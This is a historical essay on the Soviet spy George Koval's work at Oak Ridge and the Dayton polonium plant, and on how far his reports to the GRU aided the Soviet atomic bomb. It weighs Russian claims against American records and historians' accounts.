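In 2007 *A Spy's Path* reported that nobody in the West knew how Koval had communicated with his controllers. Later accounts fill in some of this but do not fully agree. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he gave his information on Oak Ridge to a contact code-named "Faraday" and dealt with another, "Clyde," while he was at Dayton. According to Smithsonian Magazine, which follows Lota, Clyde also handled the reports on Oak Ridge's polonium. The Federalist's reviewer names neither contact and writes that Koval returned periodically to New York to brief Benjamin Lassen, his handler before the Army drafted Koval. Lassen may have been Faraday, Clyde or neither.

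The accounts agree better on how Koval reported. Leonardson writes that he used his leave to meet his handlers in New York. A soldier's trip to the city where he had lived and studied would not have attracted attention, and meeting in person meant he needed no radio or secret correspondence in Tennessee, where security officers were watching. But his reports were delayed because he could deliver them only when the Army gave him leave, and New York was a long train ride away.

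The information went from his contact to Moscow by courier, by coded cable and in the diplomatic pouch from the Soviet embassy in Washington. Cables were fast but suited short messages, and American codebreakers later read some of them. The pouch was slower but could carry sketches and long technical descriptions, and diplomatic custom protected it from search. Historians did not learn of Koval from the decoded cables. His contacts may have sent most of his material by hand, or the codebreakers may never have read the relevant messages.

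### Connecting Oak Ridge with Los Alamos

The most interesting of Lota's claims is that Koval told Moscow where Oak Ridge's polonium was going. Holloway told Smithsonian Magazine why this mattered. Fuchs gave the Soviets the details of the bombs' design, and Koval knew that Oak Ridge's polonium had some part in making the bomb, which helped them connect the two sites.

If Moscow had known only that a reactor in Tennessee was turning bismuth into polonium, it would not have had clear evidence of a weapon. Physicists had long used polonium mixed with beryllium as a neutron source for experiments, and James Chadwick had used one to discover the neutron in 1932. A research reactor might well make polonium for other laboratories.

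If Moscow had known only what a spy at Los Alamos could tell it, that the plutonium bomb had a polonium initiator, Soviet scientists would not have known how to get enough polonium. A ton of uranium ore contains only about a tenth of a milligram. They might have spent years trying to extract it from ore before they tried a reactor, or they might have worked out the answer themselves, since the physics was not secret.

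The shipment connects these two facts. It shows that polonium was a part of the weapon rather than a laboratory supply, and that a reactor was the way to produce it. Anyone planning a bomb program would therefore have to set aside room in a reactor for bismuth and build a plant to process it. Because polonium decays so quickly, regular shipments would suggest that the Americans were preparing to keep a supply of working bombs rather than build one or two.

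Koval's reports could corroborate Fuchs's. The two men worked for different services and are not known to have had any contact, so if both reported that polonium mattered at Los Alamos, Moscow had less reason to fear that one was mistaken or passing on false information planted by the Americans.

Lota's version leaves out a step, since polonium from Oak Ridge went to Dayton for purification before it reached Los Alamos. Lota may have shortened the story, or Koval may have known where the polonium ended up without knowing about the stop in between, which would not be surprising under compartmentalization. He could have heard about Los Alamos from other soldiers, since the Army moved men between Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Kramish made that move, and so did Oscar Seborer, another SED soldier who spied for the Soviet Union and started at Los Alamos in December 1944. Nothing is known to connect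 Seborer with Koval.

The order of events is also unclear. Fuchs handed over his fullest description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, just as Koval was leaving Oak Ridge. Koval may have given Moscow its first hint of how the bomb's chain reaction was started if he had reported the polonium shipments months earlier, but a later report would have confirmed what the NKVD already had from Fuchs. Either way, someone in Moscow had to read both men's reports to make the connection, and the two services did not usually share information.

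## Koval at Dayton, June 1945 to early 1946

At the end of June 1945 the Army moved Koval to Dayton, where chemists purified the polonium from Oak Ridge's reactor. He worked there until January 1946 and left the Army in February. Lota gives the dates and contents of two reports Koval sent about Dayton, one of which contains production figures.

### A plant in a rented playhouse

Early in 1943 Groves told Charles Thomas, research director of the Monsanto Chemical Company, about the plan to build an atomic bomb. Two scientists advising the project had already quietly looked into Thomas's background. Groves wanted him to run Los Alamos jointly with Oppenheimer, but Thomas preferred to stay at Monsanto and coordinate the final chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium from there. By early summer the project also needed polonium in quantity, and Monsanto's laboratories in Dayton agreed to produce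 it. Their contract ran from May 24, 1943.

The Department of Energy's *The Dayton Project, 1943-1945* wrongly describes polonium as existing "only in theory" at the time. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered it in 1898, and the Firestone company had already developed a process for obtaining it for use in spark plugs, but nobody had a large supply.

Thomas and his deputies thought they would need about twelve chemists. According to the Manhattan District's official history of Dayton, most of which Monsanto's own staff wrote in 1947, they had 46 full-time employees by the end of 1943, 101 a year later and 201 at the end of 1945. The SED also lent soldiers, about 34 at the peak. Almost none of the early recruits had worked with radioactive materials, and they all had to accept the job before anyone told them what it was. Dayton was still a tiny part of the Manhattan Project, having cost $2.26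 million by the end of 1945, about 0.12 percent of the project's spending.

Monsanto had trouble finding space in Dayton, which was full of war work. It considered Oak Ridge in June 1943, but no suitable building was free there. In October it took over a former seminary in Dayton, a battered three-story brick building from 1879 that the school board was using as a warehouse. This became Unit 3, the research laboratory. According to Dayton History Books, a local history site, it eventually had some 20 smaller buildings around it, covering most of a city block.

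Monsanto chose the Runnymede Playhouse for production because it was the only building in the area that the company could occupy immediately. The wealthy Talbott family had built it in the 1920s for their own recreation. It stood in Oakwood, one of Dayton's best residential suburbs, and had greenhouses, a stage, a squash court and a tennis court with a cork floor. Thomas had married a Talbott, and he promised his mother-in-law that the family would get the building back in its original condition. Negotiations still went so badly that the government began condemnation proceedings to force a lease. The production group moved in on June 1, 1944, and the playhouse became Unit 4. Polonium contaminated it so thoroughly that Thomas could not keep his promise, and crews tore it down in 1950.

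The owners heard that the playhouse would be used to make training films. Thomas assured Oakwood's council that the work would not damage the building, but could not tell its members what the work was. Monsanto tried to keep down noise, smoke and dirt to limit complaints from the neighbors, and Weiss reports that the soldiers on the project wore civilian clothes. The guards were harder to disguise, since armed men patrolled a floodlit barbed-wire fence around the clock. By the end of 1946, 43 of the project's 334 employees worked in protection. The fence and guards were no obstacle to Koval, who had a clearance and a job inside.

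Dayton stayed secret after Oak Ridge became famous. The Smyth Report gave Monsanto a single vague sentence about work on "problems arising in connection with the Los Alamos work" and did not mention what the company had made. Koval's information from Dayton therefore kept its value longer than what he had learned at Oak Ridge.

### From bismuth to Los Alamos

Monsanto's chemists started with two possible sources of polonium. One was lead residue that contained a trace of natural polonium and came from the uranium ore refinery at Port Hope, Ontario. The other was bismuth that had absorbed neutrons. In theory, this method could work on a large scale, but physicists had made only minute amounts that way, using a cyclotron. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) describes the Canadian residues as an important source in the early days, when the bismuth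 process was less certain.

The residues also contained very little polonium. Monsanto tried three ways of treating them. In December 1943, a week after finishing the first 500-pound batch, its chemists had 30 millionths of a curie available for experiments. They eventually put about 35 tons through the best of the three processes and got roughly 40 curies. At the production rate Koval later reported, Dayton made that much from bismuth in less than three days.

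In May 1945 Monsanto chose bismuth. It stripped the lead-processing equipment out of the playhouse, shipped it to Oak Ridge and built small laboratories for the bismuth process in its place. In June the reactors at Hanford began irradiating bismuth too. They were much more powerful than the one at Oak Ridge, and by the end of 1946 a ton of their bismuth could contain more than a hundred times as much polonium as a ton from Oak Ridge.

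A reactor irradiated the bismuth, which then went to the playhouse. Chemists there separated the polonium, purified it, measured it and shipped it to Los Alamos, where the first delivery arrived in the spring of 1944. Monsanto kept revising the steps between irradiation and shipment. Its history contains five successive flow charts, dated from March 1944 to September 1945, and the plant used the last version through 1946.

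Koval arrived at Dayton just after Monsanto had given up on the lead residues, and he was still there when the chemists settled on the process they kept. A spy who had left a year earlier might have sent Moscow a method the Americans were about to abandon.

### Koval's work in Dayton

Koval's transfer can be explained without supposing that the GRU was involved, though no known document explains why the Army picked him. On July 1, 1945, four days after he left Oak Ridge, Monsanto took over X-10 from the University of Chicago, and a month later the District put the Dayton work under the same contract. Dayton was also expanding its health staff, and in June it created a Health Instrument Group to build and maintain radiation instruments and measure the radioactivity in samples of all kinds. Koval had just finished a report on measuring radioactive dust. The man who became his roommate in Dayton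 also came from Oak Ridge.

Dayton needed people like Koval because polonium is very hard to contain. It spreads around a laboratory by itself, and according to the Manhattan District's history, it was "virtually impossible" to work with it without taking some into the body. When the work began, nobody knew how it affected the body. The project set its safety limit by analogy with other materials and did not begin routine urine tests of workers until June 1944. Bernard Wolf, an Army radiologist who arrived in April 1945, introduced much more thorough surveys, but contamination stayed higher than the staff wanted.

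Koval probably worked in the Health Instrument Group or in a second group, formed in July, that handled the health division's harder chemical analyses. Later accounts give him a more senior position. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, for example, calls him a health physics officer with free access to Dayton's secret facilities. But in June 1946, a few months after he left, Monsanto's company physician urged the project to add a health physicist to its staff. Either Koval had filled that role and it was vacant after he left, or he had been one of several technicians and later accounts gave him the title.

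The claim that Koval had free access is easier to accept for Dayton than for Oak Ridge, because Dayton had only two main buildings, both run by one company, and a couple of hundred people. A surveyor looking for contamination in the playhouse would soon have learned what equipment the chemists used and in what order, since the job included asking which step had caused a spill. For about two months after Japan's surrender, Wolf and two others from the health division were away surveying the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The remaining staff presumably had more work and less supervision, though there is no evidence that Koval took advantage of this.

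The official history gave production figures only in a Top Secret supplement, as it did for Clinton Laboratories, and the supplement stayed in the Area Manager's office. Koval could not have worked out the figures from health samples, because the fraction of the plant's product that got into workers depended on how careful they were. The limit for a worker was 3,000 atomic decays a minute in a day's urine, a little over a billionth of a curie, while the plant was shipping hundreds of curies.

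He would have had to read the number somewhere or hear it from a colleague, which was possible in so small a place. Monsanto used electronic counters to measure both its finished polonium and its health samples, so the people who looked after the counters had good reason to know the people who used them.

Koval also saw plant workers socially. According to Weiss, he joined a bowling league and spent the summer of 1945 dating Janet Fisher, a 22-year-old who worked at the playhouse site, as did her sister. FBI documents describe him playing bridge with the Fishers on Sunday nights. The sisters' mother was uneasy about him because he would never talk about his family. There is no sign that either sister told him anything secret.

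### The messages of December 1945 and February 1946

Lota writes that the GRU received a report from Koval on December 22, 1945, that Dayton's polonium output had risen from 300 to 500 curies a month. He writes that a second report, received on February 13, 1946, briefly described how the Americans made polonium. The GRU has the originals, as it does for the Oak Ridge reports, but these two are specific enough to check against American records of the plant.

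The best American figure to compare with the December report is from six months earlier. Miller's *Dayton, OH*, an article for the National Park Service, puts production in June 1945 at 35 curies a week, or about 150 a month. By late December, output would have had to double to reach Lota's lower figure and more than triple to reach the higher one.

There were good reasons for such a steep rise. The playhouse had its new bismuth laboratories, Hanford had started sending much richer material, and the staff doubled during 1945. Monsanto also described an almost continuous expansion to meet higher production schedules. But the laboratory lost many experienced people once the war ended, which must have slowed its work somewhat. Lota's numbers are believable on balance, but there seems to be no published American figure for the fall of 1945 to confirm them, and 500 curies may have been a target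 that the plant had yet to reach.

Even a correct number would not prove that Koval sent it, since Lota or the GRU's own historians could have taken production figures from another source. Still, the December report is better supported than most claims about his reporting. The evidence for it is the GRU's files, Koval's opportunity to learn the figure, and the figure's consistency with the plant's growth.

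The February report is harder to judge because it is unclear how much a "brief" report contained. Weiss writes that Koval gave the Soviets the American "recipe" for producing and purifying polonium. A short description could have named the raw material and the main steps, which alone would have steered a Soviet chemist away from lead residues. It could hardly have included the quantities, equipment and techniques for removing impurities that Monsanto's chemists had spent two years working out. Koval may have sent longer papers too, but this one message is not enough to support the Russian claim that the Soviet initiator followed his "recipe."

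Leonardson reports in the CIA journal that Hagedorn also credits Koval with sending the layout of the Dayton plant. The layout would have been of limited use as a model, because Monsanto had fitted the plant into a family's recreation building when nothing else was available. By late 1945 the District was already planning a replacement.

### What an output figure could tell Moscow

Polonium decays so fast that a country cannot keep accumulating it. The stock grows at first, but a larger stock loses more each month, until the loss equals the plant's monthly output. The stock then stays constant as long as the plant produces at the same rate.

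Polonium has a half-life of about 138 days, so it decays at a rate of about 15.25 percent a month. (A given batch loses only about 14 percent over a full month, because the amount left to decay keeps shrinking.) The stock stops growing when monthly decay equals monthly output, so the sustainable stock is the monthly output divided by 0.1525.

| Output (curies a month) | Basis for the figure | Stock it can sustain (curies) |
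|---|---|---|
| About 150 | Miller, for June 1945 | About 1,000 |
| 300 | Lota, before the increase | About 1,970 |
| 500 | Lota, after the increase | About 3,280 |

The stock adjusts slowly to a change in output. If it stood at 1,970 curies when output rose to 500 a month, it would rise halfway to its eventual level of 3,280 in 138 days, reaching about 2,620 curies, and would be near 3,070 after a year. It would also shrink if production fell, as happened soon after Koval left. On April 1, 1946, the project received orders to cut its safety limit for workers to 500 decays a minute, a sixth of the old limit. More than half of the production workers were over the new limit and had to stay away from polonium, and for two months the plant made only half as much. Two months at 250 curies a month would reduce a stock of 3,280 to about 2,850.

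Every bomb kept ready for use needed an initiator containing a minimum amount of polonium. Dividing the sustainable polonium stock by that minimum gives the largest number of bombs that could be ready at once. The real number would be lower, because some polonium is always in transit, lost in manufacture or in initiators that have become too weak to use.

Even without knowing how much polonium an initiator needed, a reader of the December report could tell that an increase from 300 to 500 curies a month raised the limit on initiator production by two-thirds. To calculate the number of bombs, Moscow would have had to know how much polonium went into each one, a design detail that would have had to come from Los Alamos.

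Polonium was also only one of the limits on the American arsenal. Plutonium decays so slowly that a country can stockpile it, so plutonium output determines how many bombs it can build over the years, while polonium output determines how many it can keep in working order. If the Americans were short of plutonium, they could have had polonium to spare. Moscow therefore could not have worked out the size of the arsenal from the December report. The report did suggest that four months after Japan's surrender the United States was increasing its capacity to maintain an arsenal, and Soviet planners in the winter of 1945 may have found this more useful than knowing the arsenal's size.

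### Where the initiators were made

Many accounts of Koval say he worked where the Americans made the initiators themselves. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes Dayton as the place where the implosion bomb's initiator was being developed, and suggests that the posting may therefore have been his most damaging. The Dayton Daily News' *Russian spy lived in Dayton, stole secrets* says workers assembled the bomb's triggers at the playhouse.

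The Manhattan District's history contradicts both. Los Alamos developed and manufactured the initiators for the gun-type bomb and the urchins for the implosion bomb, using polonium from Dayton. In September 1945 it moved urchin production to a new laboratory, also at Los Alamos. The first written hint that Dayton might take over the work is in a letter of April 19, 1946, about two months after Koval's discharge. Three men from Monsanto went to Los Alamos in June to see what the job involved and returned in August for about six weeks to learn it. Thomas agreed to take it on only after engineers had made the process much safer. Construction of a prefabricated hut for the work, next to the old seminary, began on December 4, 1946.

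The Department of Energy's *The Dayton Project, 1945 and Beyond* gives a different date. It places urchin production in a new 40-by-100-foot building at the playhouse from December 1945, when Koval was still in Dayton. This appears to be a mistake, because the District's history, which the page lists among its sources, describes a building of the same size built at the other site a year later.

Koval could still have learned a good deal about what the polonium was for. Monsanto's researchers made experimental neutron sources with it, so people at Dayton knew it could supply neutrons. Los Alamos set strict limits on the stray neutrons that impure polonium gave off. A chemist who heard about those limits might well have guessed that Los Alamos wanted neutrons at one particular moment and none before. But he would have had to guess how the urchin was built, or learn it from someone at Los Alamos.

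Monsanto offered Koval a job when he left the Army, but he turned it down. If he had accepted, he might have been in Dayton when the drawings for the urchin arrived from Los Alamos that summer.

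## What Koval's reports contributed to the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, told HistoryNet that its design was "a carbon-copy of the 'Fat-Man,'" the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Russian officials give Koval much of the credit for how soon the Soviet bomb was ready. His reports may well have helped, especially with polonium. But the published evidence is too limited to support their claim, and Moscow had earlier or better sources on most subjects.

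### The official claim and the motives behind it

When Putin honored Koval in November 2007, the Kremlin said that his information had considerably sped up Soviet development of the bomb. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the defense ministry's newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, reported that the initiator in the 1949 bomb was "prepared to the 'recipe' provided by military intelligence agent Delmar," meaning Koval.

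American historians were impressed at first. Ten days after the award, *A Spy's Path* cited historians who thought Koval was probably one of the most important spies of the 20th century. Holloway, the Stanford historian, called him "an enormous asset" in HistoryNet. But most of them had only just learned his name, so they were judging him by where he had worked. His postings show what information he could have given Moscow, but not what he reported or whether anyone there used it.

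Haynes was more cautious in his 2017 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, saying that historians know almost nothing about GRU operations and are not sure how much of the Koval story is reliable. He has also argued that the Russian accounts exaggerate Koval's contribution. Michael Sulick, a former head of the CIA's clandestine service, sees the publicity as part of Putin's "nationalist agenda." In *Russia honors Jewish Cold War spy*, the Associated Press likewise wrote that the tributes to Koval and to George Blake, a British double agent, seemed aimed at boosting patriotism before the parliamentary elections of December 2, 2007.

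The GRU had its own reasons to promote Koval. According to HistoryNet, it and the former KGB have been squabbling since the fall of communism over who deserves more credit for the Soviet bomb. The KGB made its case first, in 1991, when one of its officers, Vladimir Chikov, began publishing the story of "Perseus," a senior physicist who had supposedly spied inside the Manhattan Project from its beginning. Most professional historians think the KGB invented Perseus, basing him partly on Theodore Hall, a junior physicist who did spy at Los Alamos.

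In 1992 the KGB's successor released a collection of genuine wartime documents on atomic espionage. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998), it apparently did so to restore its reputation, which had suffered badly after the failed coup of August 1991. Within about a year, the KGB side of the rivalry had published both an imaginary spy and real evidence for much the same reason, so the GRU's motives do not show that its claims about Koval are false. But historians could compare the 1992 documents with other records, and they have no comparable set of reports from Koval.

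Koval's treatment after the war is weak evidence that his superiors did not think he had supplied an essential part of the bomb. In a 2003 letter to Kramish, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, he said he had received no high awards on his return. But his work was secret, and he came back during an anti-Semitic campaign that could have kept a Jewish officer from being rewarded, whatever he had sent.

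### The missing hundred pages

By March 2008 Holloway had found none of Koval's hundred or so pages in the published Soviet documents. The main Russian series of such documents has since ended, with twelve books dated from 1998 to 2010. Nine were out before Holloway's comment appeared. Two of the other three deal with the hydrogen bomb and the third is a reference volume, so they were unlikely to contain reports from Oak Ridge or Dayton.

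Zhang (2023), in *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия*, used the whole series to study what intelligence contributed to the first Soviet nuclear weapons. Zhang, a historian at Jilin University in China, compares what the spies sent with what the scientists did next, subject by subject. The article mentions neither Koval nor Delmar.

That omission is not conclusive. Zhang was not looking for Koval and does not discuss polonium. Much of the intelligence in the article has no named source, so some of it could be Koval's. The GRU may also have kept his originals and passed on summaries. But the GRU cannot have withheld everything from the war years, because the series includes other GRU material, some of it about Oak Ridge.

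Koval's reports could speed up the bomb only if they reached the scientists. According to Zhang, the GRU and the NKVD at first kept nearly all their atomic intelligence to themselves, which delayed the start of the Soviet project. This changed in October 1942, and from that November the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who soon became the project's scientific director, assessed material from both services and told them what else he needed. If Koval's news about polonium reached Kurchatov, he could compare it with Fuchs's reports, even though the two services still shared little with each other.

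### What Moscow knew before Koval could report it

For each subject, the table compares the date of the earliest known Soviet information from other sources with the date Koval could first have reported on it. The dates in the first four rows come from Zhang.

| Subject | Earliest known information from others | Koval's first opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1941 | August 1944 |
| Plutonium as a bomb material | Late 1942 | August 1944 |
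| Electromagnetic separation | January 1944 | August 1944 |
| The Oak Ridge reactor | June or July 1944 | August 1944 |
| Design of the plutonium bomb's initiator | June 1945, from Fuchs | None known |
| Making polonium in a reactor on a large scale | None known | August 1944 |
| Dayton's polonium output | None known | Summer 1945 |

Before Koval arrived, someone else had told Moscow even about the Oak Ridge reactor. In the summer of 1944 the GRU sent two sets of documents on reactors. One contained drawings, test records and instrument data from the first American reactor, in Chicago, along with a secret handbook of the physical constants needed to design one. The other reported that a new reactor called Clinton, the one at Oak Ridge, had been running since November 4, 1943. Koval could still have added a great deal of detail about it.

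Kurchatov's memoranda make it hard to believe some admirers' claim that a report Koval sent in 1945 led the Soviet Union to choose plutonium. In March 1943, Kurchatov explained to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official overseeing the work, how uranium turns into plutonium. The NKVD collected more information at Kurchatov's request in April, and he did calculations to check it. In July, before Koval had entered the Army's college program, Kurchatov made both plutonium and uranium priorities for research. Reports from Britain and the United States had by then confirmed that plutonium would work in a bomb.

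The project still had to choose between the two materials, and it came to favor plutonium in 1945. Zhang attributes this directly to agents' reports that the two American bombs weighed the same but the plutonium bomb was much more powerful and efficient. People at Los Alamos knew this, but a radiation surveyor at Oak Ridge would not normally have learned it.

Koval should have been more useful on electromagnetic separation, the method used at Y-12. In July 1944 Kurchatov put it at the top of his list of theoretical problems for further study, and Soviet intelligence had orders to find drawings and photographs of the equipment. Koval reached Oak Ridge a month later and spent ten months near the largest plant of this kind in the world. Yet the Soviets succeeded with the method a year later than with diffusion, a delay Zhang attributes to a late start and a shortage of intelligence. A valuable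 report arrived in April 1945. Zhang does not identify its source, which may have been Koval. But the shortage is hard to explain if he was regularly sending details of Y-12.

### Oak Ridge after the Smyth Report

Koval's description of Oak Ridge lost much of its value in August 1945, when the Smyth Report made the basics public. A Russian translation came out in Moscow in 1946. Gudin, who has written about a Urals institute's part in the Soviet project, quotes the report's praise for the courage and persistence of the people who worked on gaseous diffusion.

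The Soviet government could not have done much with Koval's description of Oak Ridge before the Smyth Report appeared in August 1945. It created the special committee that ran its crash program about a week after the report, on August 20. Until that summer the project had been mostly laboratory research and early design work, though in May Kurchatov had made designing a diffusion plant an urgent task. Koval may have told Moscow about Oak Ridge's layout and purpose months before the public knew, but the Soviet Union was not yet building its own plants then.

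The Smyth Report left out much of the engineering, so a spy could still have supplied valuable information about Oak Ridge after August 1945, but only engineering details such as how workers made K-25's barriers or kept its pumps from leaking. Russian accounts have not shown that Koval sent such details.

His knowledge of health physics might also have been useful, because the Soviet plants faced the same dangers. He could have described American instruments, safety limits and ways of measuring dust. If he did, the managers of the first Soviet plutonium plant took little notice, since workers there received very large doses of radiation in its early years. Better safety would have protected workers but would not necessarily have sped up work on the bomb.

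Koval's information from Dayton, by contrast, was still secret when the Soviet Union began spending heavily on the bomb.

### The initiator and its "recipe"

Krasnaya Zvezda's word "recipe" could mean the design of the initiator or the method of producing its polonium. Koval cannot have been the main source for the design. Fuchs gave it to the NKVD's courier in June 1945 as part of his description of the plutonium bomb, and he admitted this in his 1950 confession. The documents released in 1992 confirm that Soviet intelligence had the bomb's design in detail. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, one was detailed enough to help the Soviet Union build an exact copy.

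Koval did not reach Dayton until the end of that June, and nobody made initiators there while he was there. Anything he learned about the design would have come after a description from a physicist who had worked on the bomb.

Holloway suggested in 2008 that the Soviets would have learned from Koval's reports on polonium which element the initiator needed. This would have been new to them only if Koval had reported it from Oak Ridge before Fuchs's description reached Moscow, and no published account gives a date for such a report.

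HistoryNet cites the Soviet copy of Fat Man as evidence that Koval gave Soviet scientists a head start, but the copy is much better evidence of Fuchs's contribution, since it required a design. Copying the bomb did make Koval's knowledge more relevant, because it committed the Soviet Union to an initiator that needed polonium, and Fuchs could tell the Soviets much less about how to produce polonium.

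### How Soviet chemists made polonium

Soviet chemists first made experimental quantities of polonium at NII-9, a research institute in Moscow, and established regular production in 1948. Like Dayton, they used irradiated bismuth. At first they irradiated it in F-1, the experimental reactor that Kurchatov's laboratory had started in December 1946, and later they could use the first Soviet industrial reactor, which began operating in June 1948. To extract the polonium, they let it collect on powdered bismuth or copper and repeated the process to concentrate it. The German chemist Willy Marckwald had used the same principle in 1902, when he collected polonium on a stick of bismuth.

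The Soviet project also had experienced radiochemists. One of them, Zinaida Yershova, was running the radium laboratory at a state institute for rare metals when Kurchatov brought her into the project in 1943, according to *Зинаида Васильевна Ершова (1904-1995)*, a Russian biographical article. Her first job was to develop a way of producing uranium, and by 1945 she was directing a pilot plant that cast uranium ingots. This kind of experience would have helped, but the chemists would still have had to learn how to handle large amounts of polonium.

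The Soviet scientists' choice of bismuth is consistent with Koval having helped them, but it is almost as easy to explain without him. Physicists already knew that bismuth turned into polonium when it absorbed neutrons, and a reactor was an obvious source of plentiful neutrons. Once the Soviet Union had a reactor, its scientists had good reason to try putting bismuth in it.

The claim that Soviet chemists followed Koval's "recipe" depends on the word of Russian officials. Historians have not shown that the Soviet process shared any arbitrary feature of Monsanto's process at Dayton, such as an unnecessary step or an oddly chosen quantity, which would suggest copying. They also have not produced stronger evidence, such as a laboratory report that mentions the American method.

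### The kinds of help Koval could have given

Stolen information can help a project by supplying a new fact, confirming another source, saving people from a dead end, or showing how much a rival can produce. These benefits differ greatly in value. Zhang credits spies with giving Soviet scientists the idea of implosion, which changed the design of their bomb. But when Soviet scientists calculated in early 1944 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of explosive material, intelligence only confirmed their result, which let them proceed with more confidence.

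The facts from Koval's reports most likely to be new to the Soviets were that the Americans were making polonium from bismuth in reactors, and how much of it Dayton was producing. The evidence that he reported them still depends on Lota's account.

Koval more plausibly confirmed what other sources had reported, because he worked in the places they described from a distance. The NKVD had three sources at Los Alamos on the plutonium bomb and could check them against one another, so it did not need Koval for that. Moscow's information on production was less reliable. In January 1943 Moscow heard that the United States had built a diffusion plant that could make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, two years before K-25 started up. The GRU's 1944 report put the Oak Ridge reactor's output at a milligram of plutonium a day, when the reactor was making hundreds of times as much. Koval could have corrected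 the second figure if he had seen production records, but no published document shows that he did.

Koval might also have saved Soviet chemists time. In February 1946, when the GRU received his short account of how the Americans made polonium, the Soviet Union had no working reactor, so its chemists could have been tempted to extract polonium from the residues of uranium ore, as Monsanto had done. Learning that the company had switched to bismuth could have persuaded them not to. This is the best argument that Koval helped build the bomb, but it assumes both that his message reached the chemists and that they would otherwise have wasted time on residues.

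The Soviet Union did not avoid every dead end that the Americans had found at Oak Ridge. It opened an electromagnetic plant in 1950 and later assigned it other work because the method was so expensive. The Americans had closed the first-stage units of their electromagnetic plant, Y-12, in September 1945. Soviet planners may have known about its problems and still wanted a backup in case diffusion failed, so their decision does not prove that they lacked good information about Y-12.

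The strongest evidence about what Koval sent concerns the scale of American production. His figures for Dayton might have helped the Soviets decide how large a polonium plant they would eventually want, but making the polonium for a single test did not require knowing how much the Americans produced each month. These figures were therefore more useful for judging the American arsenal than for building the first Soviet bomb.

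### Why nobody can say how many months he saved

The Kremlin's claim implies that the 1949 test would have come noticeably later without Koval. How much later depends on whether polonium was holding up the test. The Soviets were working on the explosives, the plutonium and the polonium initiator at the same time, and the bomb could not be ready before the slowest of these. Plutonium was probably the slowest, since the industrial reactor that made it started only in June 1948.

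If the initiators were ready before the plutonium, Koval's reports would have brought the test forward only if they saved the chemists more time than that lead, and then only by the difference. If the initiators were ready five months early, for example, and Koval had saved the chemists four months, the test would have taken place on the same date without him.

Regular polonium production began in 1948, at least eight months before the test. Making and testing initiators took some of that time, and it is unclear how much was left over. The time Koval saved the chemists is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows what they would have tried without his reports or how many of those reports they saw.

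Overlap between sources also complicates the estimate. If Moscow could learn the same fact from both Koval and Fuchs, losing either one might have made no difference, and crediting each with the full time saved would count the same months twice. Soviet scientists could also have found most of what Koval described about Oak Ridge in the Smyth Report, which was on public sale.

American forecasts do not show how much time spying saved the Soviet Union either. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the CIA estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet test came a few months before the start of that range and about four years before the end. Spying may explain the difference, but the forecasters may also have underestimated Soviet scientists, or how many people and how much money Stalin would put into the project.

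Haynes says that Soviet atomic espionage as a whole let the Soviet Union avoid American blind alleys and build its bomb at a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. The first part is persuasive, but the rest seems too strong. The Soviet crash program took four years from August 1945, whereas the Americans tested a bomb less than three years after Groves took charge, and the Soviet workforce seems to have been about as large as the American one. Espionage could still have saved a great deal, since the Soviet Union was poorer and had suffered terrible damage in the war, but comparing the two projects cannot show how much. Zhang concludes that the Soviet Union could have done all the nuclear research itself with considerably more time and resources, but does not quantify the savings even for all its spies combined.

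## Koval's departure, the FBI inquiry and the disclosure of 2007

Koval turned down a job at Monsanto early in 1946, returned to New York to finish a degree, and sailed for Europe in October 1948. The FBI seems to have started looking for him only in 1954, and it kept its findings secret. The Kremlin made his name public in 2007.

### Why he refused Monsanto's offer

The job would have kept Koval inside the plant that purified polonium for American bombs. Hagedorn told The Times of Israel that she thinks his handler and others wanted him to take it. She thinks he refused because he expected a much bigger security check, which could have turned up his communist activities as a teenager. Leonardson, the CIA reviewer, has no doubt that the check would also have exposed the lies in his Army papers.

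Some people on the Manhattan Project had already gone through a check of this kind. One of them, who improved the equipment Koval used and taught Koval to maintain it, told the Nuclear Museum that the FBI had questioned many of his own relatives and his family's old friends when he joined the project.

Leonardson also points to Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, who defected in September 1945. According to an excerpt in CrimeReads from Hagedorn's biography, Gouzenko took 109 secret cables and more than a hundred other documents. They exposed Fred Rose, a member of the Canadian parliament who led a group of GRU spies in Montreal. Koval's handler, Benjamin Lassen, had used Rose to get Canadian travel papers for agents, so Rose and Lassen linked Gouzenko's documents to Koval.

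More exposures followed that winter. In November Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had run two networks of Soviet informants, told the FBI about dozens of spies. Hagedorn believes she must have known Lassen. On December 3 the New York Journal-American began a series about a Soviet agent it called "Alfred Adamson." This was a thinly disguised name for Arthur Adams, who according to The Federalist also reported to Lassen. Adams slipped away from the FBI agents following him on January 23, 1946. On February 16 the Journal-American reported that the head of an electrical company was under surveillance. Lassen ran an electrical company, though Hagedorn finds it unclear whom the paper meant.

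Koval may not have known about Gouzenko when he made up his mind. The Canadian arrests reached the newspapers only in mid-February, the month the Army discharged him, and the New York Times first covered the defection on March 5. Moscow had learned of the defection almost at once from Kim Philby, its agent high in British intelligence. If Hagedorn is right that Koval's handlers still wanted him to stay, they presumably thought his cover was intact. The background check looks like the stronger reason for his refusal, because he could foresee it without news from Canada.

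Gouzenko's defection also led Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's deputy, to order Soviet stations abroad to let staff and agents know only what concerned their own tasks. Groves had imposed essentially the same rule on the Manhattan Project, and Koval already worked that way.

### New York and the voyage home

Koval moved back to the Bronx and returned to City College, where he joined an honorary fraternity of electrical engineers and graduated with honors on February 1, 1948. According to The Times of Israel, he began asking Moscow to bring him home within about a year of the war's end. It is not clear why he had to wait until 1948.

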